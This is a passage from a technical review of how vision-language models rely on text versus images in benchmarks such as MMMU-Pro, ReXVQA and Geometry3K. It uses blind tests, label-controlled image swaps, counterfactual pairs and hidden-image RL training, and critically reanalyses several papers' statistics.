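| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
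| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Every blind score is well above chance, even on MMMU-Pro, despite the filtering by Yue and colleagues. But corrected retention is between 0.25 and 0.64, much lower than the headline figures. The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, the figures were 37.9% and 39.9 points.

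All the models ran in their reasoning modes except Claude Opus 4.5, which ran with its default settings because the platform offered no reasoning mode for it. Asadi and colleagues did not compare any model with a version from before its reinforcement learning, so their results show how much of these benchmarks strong models can answer from text, but not whether reinforcement learning made that share larger or smaller.

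### Removing the image silently or asking for a guess

Test designers often look for flawed questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Using GPT-5.1, Asadi and colleagues compared this method with silent removal, in which the model isn't told that the image is missing. Their guessing prompt included the instruction "Take your best guess based on your knowledge". Accuracy was lower with this prompt than with silent removal on all three benchmarks in the comparison. Silent removal gave the higher score in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, the guessing prompt gave the higher score in 5, and the two tied in 2.

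Asadi and colleagues propose that a model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if the image were there. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy in another of their experiments, which gives some support to this explanation, since the name may have helped the model recall what such questions and answers look like. But the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, and any change of wording can shift a model's score. Without a control that changes the prompt but still doesn't mention the missing image, the two separate ways of reasoning remain a hypothesis, and the researchers describe their account of the mechanism as inferential.

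Whatever the mechanism, a filter that prompts a model to guess will miss some questions that the same model can answer when it isn't told the image is missing.

### A text-only model at the top of an X-ray benchmark

A blind test of an existing model can also underestimate how much the text alone reveals about the answers, because the model may not have learned that benchmark's patterns. To find out how much a model could learn from the text, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with no vision encoder, on 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On the held-out test set, the model scored higher than every frontier vision-language model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

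Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test questions during its original training. It more likely learned patterns in the wording of the benchmark's questions and options, like those Xiang and colleagues describe.

The comparison with radiologists favors the text-only model, which was trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, while the radiologists had not studied them. The model was also trained with supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that the text of ReXVQA contains enough information for a top score, but not that the frontier models used that information. They scored lower than the text-only model, so they evidently did not use all of it.

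### Removing the questions that text can solve

After a blind test identifies the questions that a model can answer without images, an evaluator can drop them and score the model on the rest. Asadi and colleagues call this method B-Clean. They removed each question that GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro or Gemini-3-Pro had answered correctly without its image, which left 23–26% of the questions in the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images then fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA.

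A rule this strict discards many sound questions. Even if the text contained no clue to the answer, three models guessing independently would cause the filter to remove 49% of questions with five options and 58% of those with four, because at least one model would guess correctly. The filter also keeps only the questions that every model answered wrongly without the image, so a model that sticks to its text-based answers when it receives the image will score zero on them. This may be why GPT-5.1 fell below the 20% expected from random choice on MicroVQA. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

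Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Reasoner*, used a milder filter to examine a gain from training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on text alone, with supervised fine-tuning on 114,000 worked solutions and then reinforcement learning on 57,000 mathematics questions. The resulting model, X-Reasoner, did better than the original on tests with images. To check whether it had only become better at questions that don't need the images, they hid the images, sampled three answers per question from both the original and the trained model, and removed the questions that the models consistently solved. They then compared the two models again on the remaining questions, with images.

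| Benchmark | Questions removed | Gain on all questions | Gain on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 34% | +3.4 | +2.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | 15% | +4.3 | +3.0 |
| MathVista | 26% | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| MathVision | 15% | +4.6 | +3.2 |

The gain shrank on every benchmark but remained positive. If the scores before and after filtering come from the same settings, they also show which questions produced the gain. On MathVista, X-Reasoner answered 62 more of the 1,000 questions correctly than the original model. Only about 20 of these were among the 743 questions that survived the filter, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from the quarter of the benchmark that the models could solve from text. On MMMU-Pro and MathVision, the removed questions accounted for about 40% of the gain. Some concentration is inevitable because the filter selected questions partly by whether the trained model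 itself answered them correctly without the image.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the remaining gain reflects "true multimodal reasoning capabilities", but the filter is too lenient to guarantee this. It keeps questions that a model solves without the image in two out of three attempts, so part of the remaining gain could still come from text. Still, it is hard to attribute all of it to such questions, and the result fits the pattern in which a model uses images at test time without having trained on any. Neither stage of X-Reasoner's training used images, and the check doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of fine-tuning.

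### How far newer tests resist

Some benchmarks from late 2026 are much harder to answer without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) presents 522 questions about photographs and silent videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The model writes its own answer, and a judge model checks it against a list of required points. People score 93.1%. GPT-6-astra, the best of 25 models, scores 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, a naive retention of 0.12. It passed only 4 questions in all three blind attempts. Its blind successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and made up the supporting detail.

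In the same control, blind accuracy was 2.4% on questions about still images and 11.7% on questions about videos. It seems that either the wording of the video questions reveals more about the answers, or more of those questions have only two options.

The 6.6% is a large improvement on the 45–50% that frontier models reached on MMMU-Pro. The lack of answer options and the choice of questions probably both contribute, but the control doesn't separate their effects. The control also tests a model that hasn't trained on questions of this type. Most of the clues in the X-ray benchmark emerged only after a model had trained on 100,000 examples, and that test would be hard to run with a set of 522 questions.

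### What a correct blind answer leaves open

If a model answers a question correctly in a blind test often enough to rule out luck, it can reach the answer without the image, but it may still use the image when it has one. For example, a model that answers 10 from the text alone on the stated version of the triangle problem may, when given the diagram, still read the lengths from it or use it to check the text.

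Overall scores leave even more uncertainty about how often a model needs the image. GPT-5.1 got 76.0% of MMMU-Pro right with images and 47.9% without. If it also got every question in that 47.9% right with the image, then it needed the image for 28.1% of the benchmark. But adding an image can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as Zhang and colleagues show with a problem that their trained model solved only without the picture. Allowing for such cases, the share of questions that GPT-5.1 answered correctly only with the image could range from 28.1% to 52.1%. Comparing answers question by question would narrow this range, but would not show how the model reached the answers it gave both with and without the image.

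Comparing only final answers can also miss the image's effect on a model's confidence. On POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes", Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to "yes" and "no". The models strongly favoured "yes" with the photograph but had little preference without it. A model with little preference may still output "yes" and count as having answered without the image, even though the photograph greatly increased its confidence. To find out whether a model's answer follows the picture, an evaluator has to keep a picture in place and change what it shows.

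## Tests that swap or alter the image

Suppose an evaluator replaces the diagram in the drawn version of the triangle problem with one showing legs of 5 and 12. The text stays the same, but the correct answer changes from 10 to 13. If the model still answers 10, it did not use the leg lengths in the new diagram. Unlike in a blind test, the model receives a normal-looking diagram and can answer in its usual way.

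Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran both kinds of test on the same models. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, but replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B mostly declined to answer. Every answer that it and two other models did give was "no", so their accuracy with the cat depended only on how often "no" was correct. Swapping one X-ray for another showed that all three models do use the image.

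An unchanged answer is informative only if the new image changes the correct answer, so the test's usefulness depends heavily on how the evaluator chooses or makes that image.

### What each change should do to the answer

| Change to the image | What a model that reads the image correctly should do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random image from the same benchmark | Often change its answer | Nobody knows the correct answer for the new image, which may be the same as before |
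| Another image with the same label | Keep its answer | A model that ignores the image also keeps its answer |
| Another image with the opposite label | Switch its answer | The two images differ in many ways besides the label |
| Relevant region blacked out | Often change its answer | Evidence may remain elsewhere in the image |
| Irrelevant region of the same size blacked out | Keep its answer | The region may contain some evidence after all |
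| Counterfactual pair, in which one visual fact differs | Give a different, known answer to each image | Someone has to build or edit the images |

Some of these changes serve as controls for others. A model that answers erratically will often change its answer after an opposite-label swap, but about as often after a same-label swap. Similarly, blacking out an irrelevant region shows how often a black rectangle changes the answer regardless of what it covers.

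### Random swaps in medical models trained with RLVR

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) used random image swaps to compare models with and without reinforcement learning. It tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original model, one trained with RLVR on about 23,000 text-only medical questions, and one trained with RLVR on PMC-VQA, a set of questions about varied medical images. The two trained versions, called the text-trained and image-trained models here, came from an earlier project, MedVLThinker.

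The test used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: PMC-VQA itself, PathVQA (microscope images of tissue), and SLAKE and VQA-RAD (both radiology). Each model answered every question with the real image, with a grey canvas and with a random image from the same benchmark. Zafar and colleagues define a visual reliance score (VRS) and image sensitivity (IS) as

$$\text{VRS} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{swapped}}, \qquad \text{IS} = P(a_{\text{real}} \neq a_{\text{swapped}})$$

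The VRS is the accuracy a model loses when it gets the wrong image. Image sensitivity is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes, whether or not either answer is correct.

| Benchmark | Model | Real image | Grey canvas | Swapped image | VRS | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | Untrained | 62% | 48% | 62% | 0.00 | 42% |
| PathVQA | Text-trained | 56% | 52% | 65% | −0.09 | 46% |
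| PathVQA | Image-trained | 60% | 48% | 56% | 0.04 | 32% |
| PMC-VQA | Untrained | 50% | 29% | 25% | 0.25 | 63% |
| PMC-VQA | Text-trained | 44% | 30% | 25% | 0.19 | 65% |
| PMC-VQA | Image-trained | 57% | 48% | 44% | 0.13 | 55% |
| SLAKE | Untrained | 60% | 53% | 43% | 0.17 | 45% |
| SLAKE | Text-trained | 62% | 46% | 44% | 0.18 | 47% |
| SLAKE | Image-trained | 55% | 45% | 49% | 0.06 | 43% |
| VQA-RAD | Untrained | 54% | 44% | 45% | 0.09 | 43% |
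| VQA-RAD | Text-trained | 63% | 51% | 49% | 0.14 | 42% |
| VQA-RAD | Image-trained | 63% | 44% | 46% | 0.17 | 29% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves accuracy while weakening the models' use of images. Their main evidence is overall image sensitivity, which was 48.2% for the untrained model, 50.0% for the text-trained model and 39.8% for the image-trained model. The drop from the untrained to the image-trained model is about 2.4 standard errors if we treat their answers as independent samples, so it is probably not noise. The other overall differences are much less certain. Average accuracy rose by only nine questions out of 400 for the image-trained model and fell by one for the text-trained model. Average VRS fell from 0.127 to 0.100 with image training, a change smaller than its standard error.

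It is also unclear how bad a sensitivity of 39.8% is, because some swapped images will have the same correct answer as the original. Some of the other 60.2% of answers may therefore be based on the image, though Zafar and colleagues say that they all ignore it entirely. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions where each answer is right for half of the images, a model that reads every image correctly will keep its answer after half of the random swaps.

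Image sensitivity also counts switches from one wrong answer to another. Zafar and colleagues report how often a swap turned a right answer into a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. Subtracting both from image sensitivity leaves the switches that didn't affect correctness, which fell from 7.4% of questions in the untrained model to 3.3% in the image-trained one. This decline accounts for about half of the drop in sensitivity and does not necessarily mean that the model makes worse use of images.

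**PathVQA.** The text-trained model scored 56% with the right images and 65% with random ones, which gives the VRS of −0.09. Zafar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned text patterns that relevant images disrupt. But the difference is only nine questions, and the 95% interval for the VRS runs from −0.21 to 0.05, so the model may not do better with the wrong images. None of the three models, including the untrained one, did measurably better on PathVQA with the right image than with a random one.

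The untrained model's results on PathVQA show that a model can be sensitive to an image without using it correctly. Swapping the images changed 42% of its answers but left its accuracy at 62%, so the swaps corrected as many answers as they spoiled. A blind test alone would have made the model look better, because its accuracy fell by 14 points when a grey canvas replaced the images.

Both trained models scored 63% on VQA-RAD, and Zafar and colleagues argue that the models reached this score in different ways. When grey canvases replaced the images, the text-trained model kept 81% of its accuracy, which they attribute to text-only shortcuts. But the untrained model also kept 81% (its accuracy fell from 54% to 44%), so this result isn't evidence that training increased the model's reliance on text.

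The image-trained model changed only 29% of its answers after a swap, compared with 43% for the untrained model, yet its VRS was higher (0.17 compared with 0.09). This may be because its changes depended more on having the right image. Of its 29 changed answers, at least 17 were correct with the real image and wrong with the swapped one, and at most 6 were the reverse. Zafar and colleagues suggest that the model learned more reliable text shortcuts, but these can't explain the higher VRS, because a shortcut that uses only text gives the same answer whichever image is present. With 100 questions, though, the difference in VRS could easily be chance.

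The clearest evidence of text-only shortcuts comes from PMC-VQA, the benchmark the image-trained model was trained on. Its accuracy there was 7 points higher than the untrained model's with real images, but 19 points higher with either grey canvases or swapped images. Each 19-point difference is nearly three standard errors. The text-trained model, which was trained on other medical questions, showed no such improvement. Training on PMC-VQA with the images in place seems to have taught the model to answer more of these questions without the right image, probably by learning patterns in their wording and options. The image-trained model was still 13 points more accurate with the right image than without it.

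### When the model notices the swap

A random swap can pair a question with an unsuitable image. In one of Zafar and colleagues' examples, a chest X-ray replaces the abdominal CT scan for a question about whether the liver is normal. The image-trained model first called the liver normal, but after the swap it answered that a chest X-ray is the wrong kind of image and that it could not be sure. This counts as a changed answer under image sensitivity, although the model had only recognized the type of image and may not have examined the liver in either one.

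The text-trained model also recognized the chest X-ray and noted that it shows the liver poorly, but it still called the liver normal. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to process the image.

Zafar and colleagues also counted responses that described something in the image but gave the same answer after the swap. These made up 38% of the untrained model's responses and 43% of the image-trained model's. The researchers call this "hallucinated visual reasoning", but the count would include cases where the model accurately described two different healthy livers and so gave the same answer for both.

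### Swaps that control the correct answer

Lotfinia and colleagues avoid much of this ambiguity by replacing each chest X-ray only with another chest X-ray, chosen by label. If the question is whether pneumonia is present, a same-label swap uses an X-ray from another patient for whom the answer is the same, and an opposite-label swap uses one from a patient for whom it is different. They tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 questions, 1,852 of which ask whether a finding is present and allow both swaps. Five systems received the X-ray and the question, two language models received only the question, and a simple classifier built on RAD-DINO, a vision encoder for X-rays, received only the image.

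Among the answers that were correct with the original X-ray, let U be the share that stay the same after a same-label swap and F the share that change after an opposite-label swap. The "swap specificity premium" is

$$\text{SSP} = F - (1 - U)$$

that is, how much more often answers change when the label changes than when it doesn't. A perfect reader scores 100 points. A system that ignores the image scores zero, and so, on average, does one that answers by flipping a coin.

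| System | Unchanged, same label | Changed, opposite label | SSP | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 | Uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 | Unstable |
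| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores the image |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores the image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores the image |

The two text-only models are in the last group because they receive no images. LLaVA-Med-7B is the only system that received X-rays and ignored them, answering "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but almost as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed, so its sensitivity to the image did not help it answer the questions. Each system stayed in the same group on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a dataset from another hospital.

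Accuracy alone would not have revealed these groups. MedGemma-27B-text got 55.3% of all questions right without seeing an X-ray, more than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) or Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%). On the part of the test where every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, mainly because it usually answered "yes".

Even the systems that use the image kept 40–52% of their correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label, which made those answers wrong. A model may keep its answer because it can't distinguish the two X-rays, rather than because it relies on the question's wording. The RAD-DINO classifier doesn't process the question's text, yet it also kept about 40% of its correct answers. It has a separate component for each finding, though, so it can still be biased towards "yes" or "no" for that finding.

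When an answer follows the label, the model may be responding to something that tends to accompany the finding, such as a medical device or the way the X-ray was taken. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the second possibility using the 680 questions whose original image and both replacements were taken from the same direction. The premium on these questions was lower but still clearly positive, at 16.1 to 33.5 points for the four systems that use the image.

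The audit provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. Lotfinia and colleagues tested models as released and did not compare any of them with a version from before such training. Most systems had to answer in a single word. DeepSeek-R1-7B, the only one run as a reasoning model, received no images.

An earlier version of the audit, which Lotfinia and colleagues posted in June 2026, had a same-label swap and two kinds of occlusion but no opposite-label swap. It classified five of its nine systems as using the image, three as ignoring it and one as unstable. The revision leaves out GPT-5, which was in the first group, because some of the analysis needs the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. The other eight systems stayed in their groups, but one of the headline results changed. The best text-only model was 5.7 points less accurate than the best multimodal one in the earlier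 version, and is 14.1 points less accurate on the revised set of questions.

### Blacking out part of the image

For 452 of the questions, a radiologist had drawn a box around the visible evidence for the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out this box and counted how many correct answers changed. As controls, they blacked out a same-sized rectangle either in a far corner of the image or at a comparable place in the chest, usually the mirror position on the other side.

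| System | Marked region | Comparable region | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

For all four systems, hiding the marked region changed more answers than hiding another region, but the size of the difference depends on the control. The marked region seems nearly twice as important to Qwen3-VL-32B as the corner, but the difference between the marked region and a similar part of the chest is only 4 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 8.0. The similar part is also an imperfect control because it mirrors the marked region, so it may show evidence of the finding when a disease affects both lungs.

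Most correct answers stayed the same when the region marked as evidence was hidden, but they didn't necessarily come from the text. The RAD-DINO classifier, which takes only the image as input, kept 94% of its correct answers. Two radiologists who read 100 of the same X-rays changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers when the marked region was hidden. They were told to judge from the rest of the image if necessary, and it often contains enough evidence. The boxes were also imprecise. In a sample of 120, one radiologist found that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and another found that 47 did. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore based the groups in the revised audit on swaps alone.

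### Counterfactual pairs and pair accuracy

X-rays from two patients differ in many ways, so it is hard to know which difference changed a model's answer. A counterfactual pair removes most of this uncertainty by using two images that are the same except for one fact, with the same question but different correct answers. For example, a test designer could draw triangle ABC once with legs of 6 and 8 and once with legs of 5 and 12.

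Pair accuracy is the share of pairs on which a model answers both members correctly. If C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over N pairs with members a and b,

$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

A model that ignores the image uses only the question, which is the same for both members of a pair. If it always chooses the most probable next token, it gives the same answer both times. That answer can't be correct for both images, so the model never gets a whole pair right and its pair accuracy is zero, however good its language prior is. Its ordinary accuracy could still be as high as 50%, if it answered correctly for one member of every pair.

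The guarantee does not hold when answers are sampled randomly. If a model that ignores the image gives the two correct answers with probabilities p and q, it solves the pair with probability pq, which can be as high as one quarter. Pair accuracy is also strict for models that do use the image. A model that reads each image correctly 67% of the time, independently, has a pair accuracy of about 45%.

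Ye and colleagues built 600 such pairs from coordinate plots. Each question names a point and asks for its coordinate, so the model has to find the point and read its position. People checked 60 pairs from the wider set of tests and confirmed all of them. With the images removed, every model tested scored zero on the 600 pairs, including Gemma-3, whose blind retention on ordinary free-form questions was 0.73.

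Ordinary training on geometry problems had little effect on these pairs. After 100 steps on Geometry3K with real diagrams, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's pair accuracy on named points had risen by 0.018, which Ye and colleagues count as equivalent to no change. Pair accuracy rose much more, by 0.143, on a related test in which an arrow marks the point, so the model only has to read its value and doesn't have to find it by name.

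### A skill that declined during long training

Ye and colleagues then trained the same 3B model for 400 steps, again with real images. They also let the vision encoder change in these two runs. The table shows accuracy on the Geometry3K test set and pair accuracy on named points.

| Step | Run 1: benchmark | Run 1: pairs | Run 2: benchmark | Run 2: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.455 | 0.175 | 0.455 |
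| 100 | 0.431 | 0.477 | 0.428 | 0.465 |
| 150 | 0.463 | 0.465 | 0.446 | 0.468 |
| 200 | 0.483 | 0.450 | 0.496 | 0.447 |
| 300 | 0.464 | 0.440 | 0.449 | 0.400 |
| 400 | 0.436 | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.413 |

By step 400, benchmark accuracy had risen from 0.175 to 0.436 and 0.453 in the two trained models, while pair accuracy had fallen from 0.455 to 0.407 and 0.413. The trained models solved 29 and 25 fewer pairs than the untrained model, and the 95% intervals for both losses exclude zero. Ye and colleagues call this "grounding corrosion". Someone who compared only the benchmark scores before and after training could easily conclude that the model had become better at reading diagrams.

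Benchmark accuracy peaked at step 200 in both runs, when pair accuracy was still within 0.01 of its starting value. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the best benchmark score would have avoided most of the drop in pair accuracy, but the model would not have improved at locating points.

A benchmark score can also stay stable while the questions a model gets right change. Between steps 100 and 400, the first run gained a net three correct answers out of 601, but 137 answers changed between right and wrong.

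Ye and colleagues do not identify the cause of the decline. The long runs differed from their 100-step experiments in length, training data and reward, as well as in the trainable encoder. They also had no matching long run with hidden images, so the comparison can't show whether the real images contributed to the decline. Larger models may not be affected. After 100 steps on Geometry3K with real images and a frozen encoder, the 7B model's pair accuracy on named points had risen by 0.035, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.058.

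Despite the decline, the 3B model still solved about 41% of the pairs. A deterministic model that ignored the images would have solved none, so the decline does not mean that the 3B model stopped using them.

The mistakes in some of Ye and colleagues' shorter runs also look more like misreadings than answers given without using the plot. They trained three 3B models for 100 steps with grey canvases and tested them on real plots. Each model failed 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and on 39 individual plots all three gave the same wrong answer. In 15 of these cases, the answer was the correct number with the wrong sign. On 29 of the 39 plots, at least one model trained with real images made the same mistake, so nothing in the training images caused these errors.

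## Training runs in which the images are hidden

Blind training directly tests whether a model learned to use pictures because of the images in its training data. Blind tests and image swaps can only show that a finished model uses the picture. Researchers run the same reinforcement learning twice, once with the real training images and once with them hidden. They keep the starting model, questions, known answers, reward and number of updates the same, and test both trained models with real images.

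### Hiding the images and measuring the gain

Ye and colleagues trained some models on the question text alone and others with a grey canvas in place of every image. Zhang and colleagues used blank images, and in separate runs gave each question a random image from the same dataset. Xiang and colleagues used black images.

Blind training differs from the text-only training that Liu and colleagues used for X-Reasoner, in which the mathematics questions were complete without a picture. In blind training, hiding the image removes information that the model needs to answer many of the questions, as it would for the drawn version of the triangle problem.

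Let a₀ be the accuracy of the starting model, a_real the accuracy after training with real images, and a_hidden the accuracy after training with hidden ones. All three come from tests with real images. Then

$$\text{blind gain} = a_{\text{hidden}} - a_0, \qquad \text{blind-gain share} = \frac{a_{\text{hidden}} - a_0}{a_{\text{real}} - a_0}$$

Two papers use the symbol ρ_blind for different quantities. Xiang and colleagues use it for the blind-gain share, so a value of 0.5 means that training without images produced half of the usual gain. Ye and colleagues call that share a "recovery share" and use ρ_blind for chance-corrected blind retention, so 0.5 means that an existing model keeps half of its above-chance accuracy when the evaluator removes the test images.

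The share can exceed 1, and it becomes unreliable when normal training barely improves the model, because the denominator is then close to zero. Both groups therefore also define the difference a_real − a_hidden, which is the effect of having the real images during training.

Two models can learn different things and still solve the same test questions, so a share of 0.5 does not mean that half of what the normally trained model learned was unrelated to images. On the triangle problem, a model trained with diagrams might learn to read the side lengths more reliably, while a blind-trained model learns to finish the calculation. If both then solve the same test questions, the share is 1, even though the first model learned from the diagrams.

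The difference between the two runs isn't a pure measure of visual learning either. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the untrained 3B model is about twice as accurate on Geometry3K with the diagrams as with grey canvases. Training with real diagrams therefore probably produces more mixed groups, which give the model more chances to improve both its algebra and its reading of diagrams.

### Half of the gain at 3B, more at 7B

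Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps on 1,288 Geometry3K questions, rewarding only correct answers. They ran each condition three times and tested the models on 601 other questions. In one condition, they replaced each diagram with a caption that Qwen2.5-VL-3B had written without being given the question. The caption contains some of the diagram's content, so this training isn't fully blind. The first row of the table gives the untrained model's accuracy, and the other rows give gains over it in percentage points.

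| Training input | Test: real diagrams | Share of normal gain | Test: grey canvases | Test: no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5% | – | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Real diagrams | +23.8 | 1 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Captions | +17.1 | 0.72 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| No image | +13.7 | 0.57 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Grey canvases | +12.5 | 0.52 | +1.4 | +3.2 |

The shares were similar in all three runs, ranging from 0.48 to 0.55 for grey canvases and from 0.54 to 0.60 for no image. Real diagrams still added about 11 points over grey canvases and nearly 7 over captions.

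Ye and colleagues ran each condition only once with the 7B model. Of the 601 questions, the untrained model answered 141 correctly, the model trained with grey canvases 257, and the model trained with real diagrams 290. Training with grey canvases therefore added 116 correct answers, compared with 149 for training with real diagrams, a ratio of 0.78. The 95% interval for this ratio is 0.64 to 0.92, but it accounts only for the choice of test questions, not for how much the result might vary if they repeated the training.

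Zhang and colleagues also trained both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K, but tested them on the four benchmarks from their blind tests. They added a condition that kept the diagram but used a program to remove the given facts and the question from the text, sometimes leaving only a general instruction to answer step by step. The table shows average accuracy over the four benchmarks, in per cent, and the share of the normal gain.

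| Training input | 3B accuracy | 3B gain | 3B share | 7B accuracy | 7B gain | 7B share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.72 | – | – | 50.89 | – | – |
| Real images | 44.74 | +5.02 | 1 | 53.52 | +2.63 | 1 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | +2.53 | 0.50 | 53.15 | +2.26 | 0.86 |
| Random images | 42.45 | +2.73 | 0.54 | 54.23 | +3.34 | 1.27 |
| Question text removed | 42.34 | +2.62 | 0.52 | 53.51 | +2.62 | 1.00 |

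The shares for blank images, 0.50 at 3B and 0.86 at 7B, are close to Ye and colleagues' 0.52 and 0.78 for grey canvases. Some agreement is to be expected, because the two studies used the same model family, source of training questions and training software. But they tested the models on different questions, and the normal gains differed greatly, at 23.8 and 5.0 points for the 3B model.

In both studies, the blind gain was a larger share of the normal gain for the larger model, but for different reasons. In Ye and colleagues' runs, the normal gain was about the same at both sizes, while the blind gain grew from 12.5 to 19.3 points. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the blind gain shrank slightly, from 2.53 to 2.26 points, but the normal gain fell by almost half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models learn more from training with corrupted inputs, but their benchmark averages don't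 support this, because the 7B model gained no more from blank images than the 3B model.

Their 7B share also depends heavily on part of one benchmark, MathVerse. They give separate scores for four versions of MathVerse, and the model trained with blank images gained less than the normally trained one on each. Its average gain on the four was 1.2 points compared with 2.3, a share of 0.52. On MathVerse as a whole, however, it gained more, 3.7 points compared with 2.4, so its advantage must come from problems outside those four versions, probably those that print the question on the diagram. If the average of the four versions replaced the overall MathVerse score, the 7B share would drop from 0.86 to about 0.63.

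MathVerse also accounts for most of the lead that the 7B model trained with random images has over normal training. Zhang and colleagues highlight this lead, but it is only 0.71 points, and they report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. On MathVista, which has 1,000 questions, the standard error of a single score near 70% is about 1.4 points. The results support the claim that 7B models gain about as much on these benchmarks with wrong or blank training images as with real ones, but not the claim that wrong images are better.

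The runs without question text are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues expected them to do better than the blank-image runs, because many geometry diagrams show the measurements and mark the unknown with an arrow or a question mark. They take the similar scores as a sign that current training may not make effective use of visual information. However, a model that can't tell what the question is will rarely earn reward for reading the diagram correctly, so it has few chances to learn from the images even if the training method could make good use of them.

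### Does the gain depend on the image at test time?

In Ye and colleagues' results on Geometry3K, nearly all of the 3B model's gain from training with hidden images disappears when the model is tested with a grey canvas or no image. Most of the gain disappears at 7B too, as the model trained with grey canvases gained 19.3 points when tested with diagrams and 5.2 when tested with canvases.

Zhang and colleagues report similar figures for blank-image tests on Geometry3K. After training with blank images, accuracy on these tests rose from 7.6% to 10.4% for the 3B model and from 9.7% to 14.1% for the 7B model.

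The results differ on their four other benchmarks, where the 3B model trained with blank images gained an average of 2.53 points when tested with real images and 1.63 with blank ones. The 7B model gained 2.26 points with real images and 2.34 with blank ones, so its average improvement did not depend on having the image during testing. These benchmarks include many questions that a model can answer from the text, such as the text-dominant problems in MathVerse. Gains on them from training with blank images could therefore come entirely from better reasoning about text, but this is a much less plausible explanation for the gain on Geometry3K.

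Ye and colleagues also tested the blind-trained models on their counterfactual pairs. When an arrow marked the point to read, pair accuracy rose by 14.3 points after training with real Geometry3K diagrams, 13.8 after training with grey canvases and 10.8 after training with no image. Blind training therefore produced most of the improvement that normal training did, even though the task requires the image.

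Training with real diagrams made more difference when the model had to find a named point. Pair accuracy fell by 2.8 points after training with grey canvases but rose negligibly after training with real diagrams. At 7B, it rose by 1.2 points with grey canvases, which could be chance, and by 3.5 points with real diagrams.

Ye and colleagues repeated the four 3B conditions with about 23,500 questions from ViRL39K, running each twice. They then tested the models on plots with questions such as "what is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?", which require the model to work out which point is meant. On plots with 8, 12 and 20 points, accuracy rose by 5.3, 7.8 and 8.5 points after training with real images, and by 4.3, 3.8 and 7.0 points after training with grey canvases. Ordinary training questions therefore taught the model little about this task, with or without their images, and most of the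 improvement did not depend on seeing the images.

### Other training questions

The share varies with the training data. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison between real and blank images on MMR1-V0, a set of 7,000 varied visual mathematics problems, and on CLEVR, an older visual reasoning dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. The table shows gains in percentage points, averaged over the same four benchmarks.

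| Model | Training questions | Gain, real images | Gain, blank images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Geometry3K | +5.02 | +2.53 | 0.50 |
| 3B | MMR1-V0 | +8.51 | +7.06 | 0.83 |
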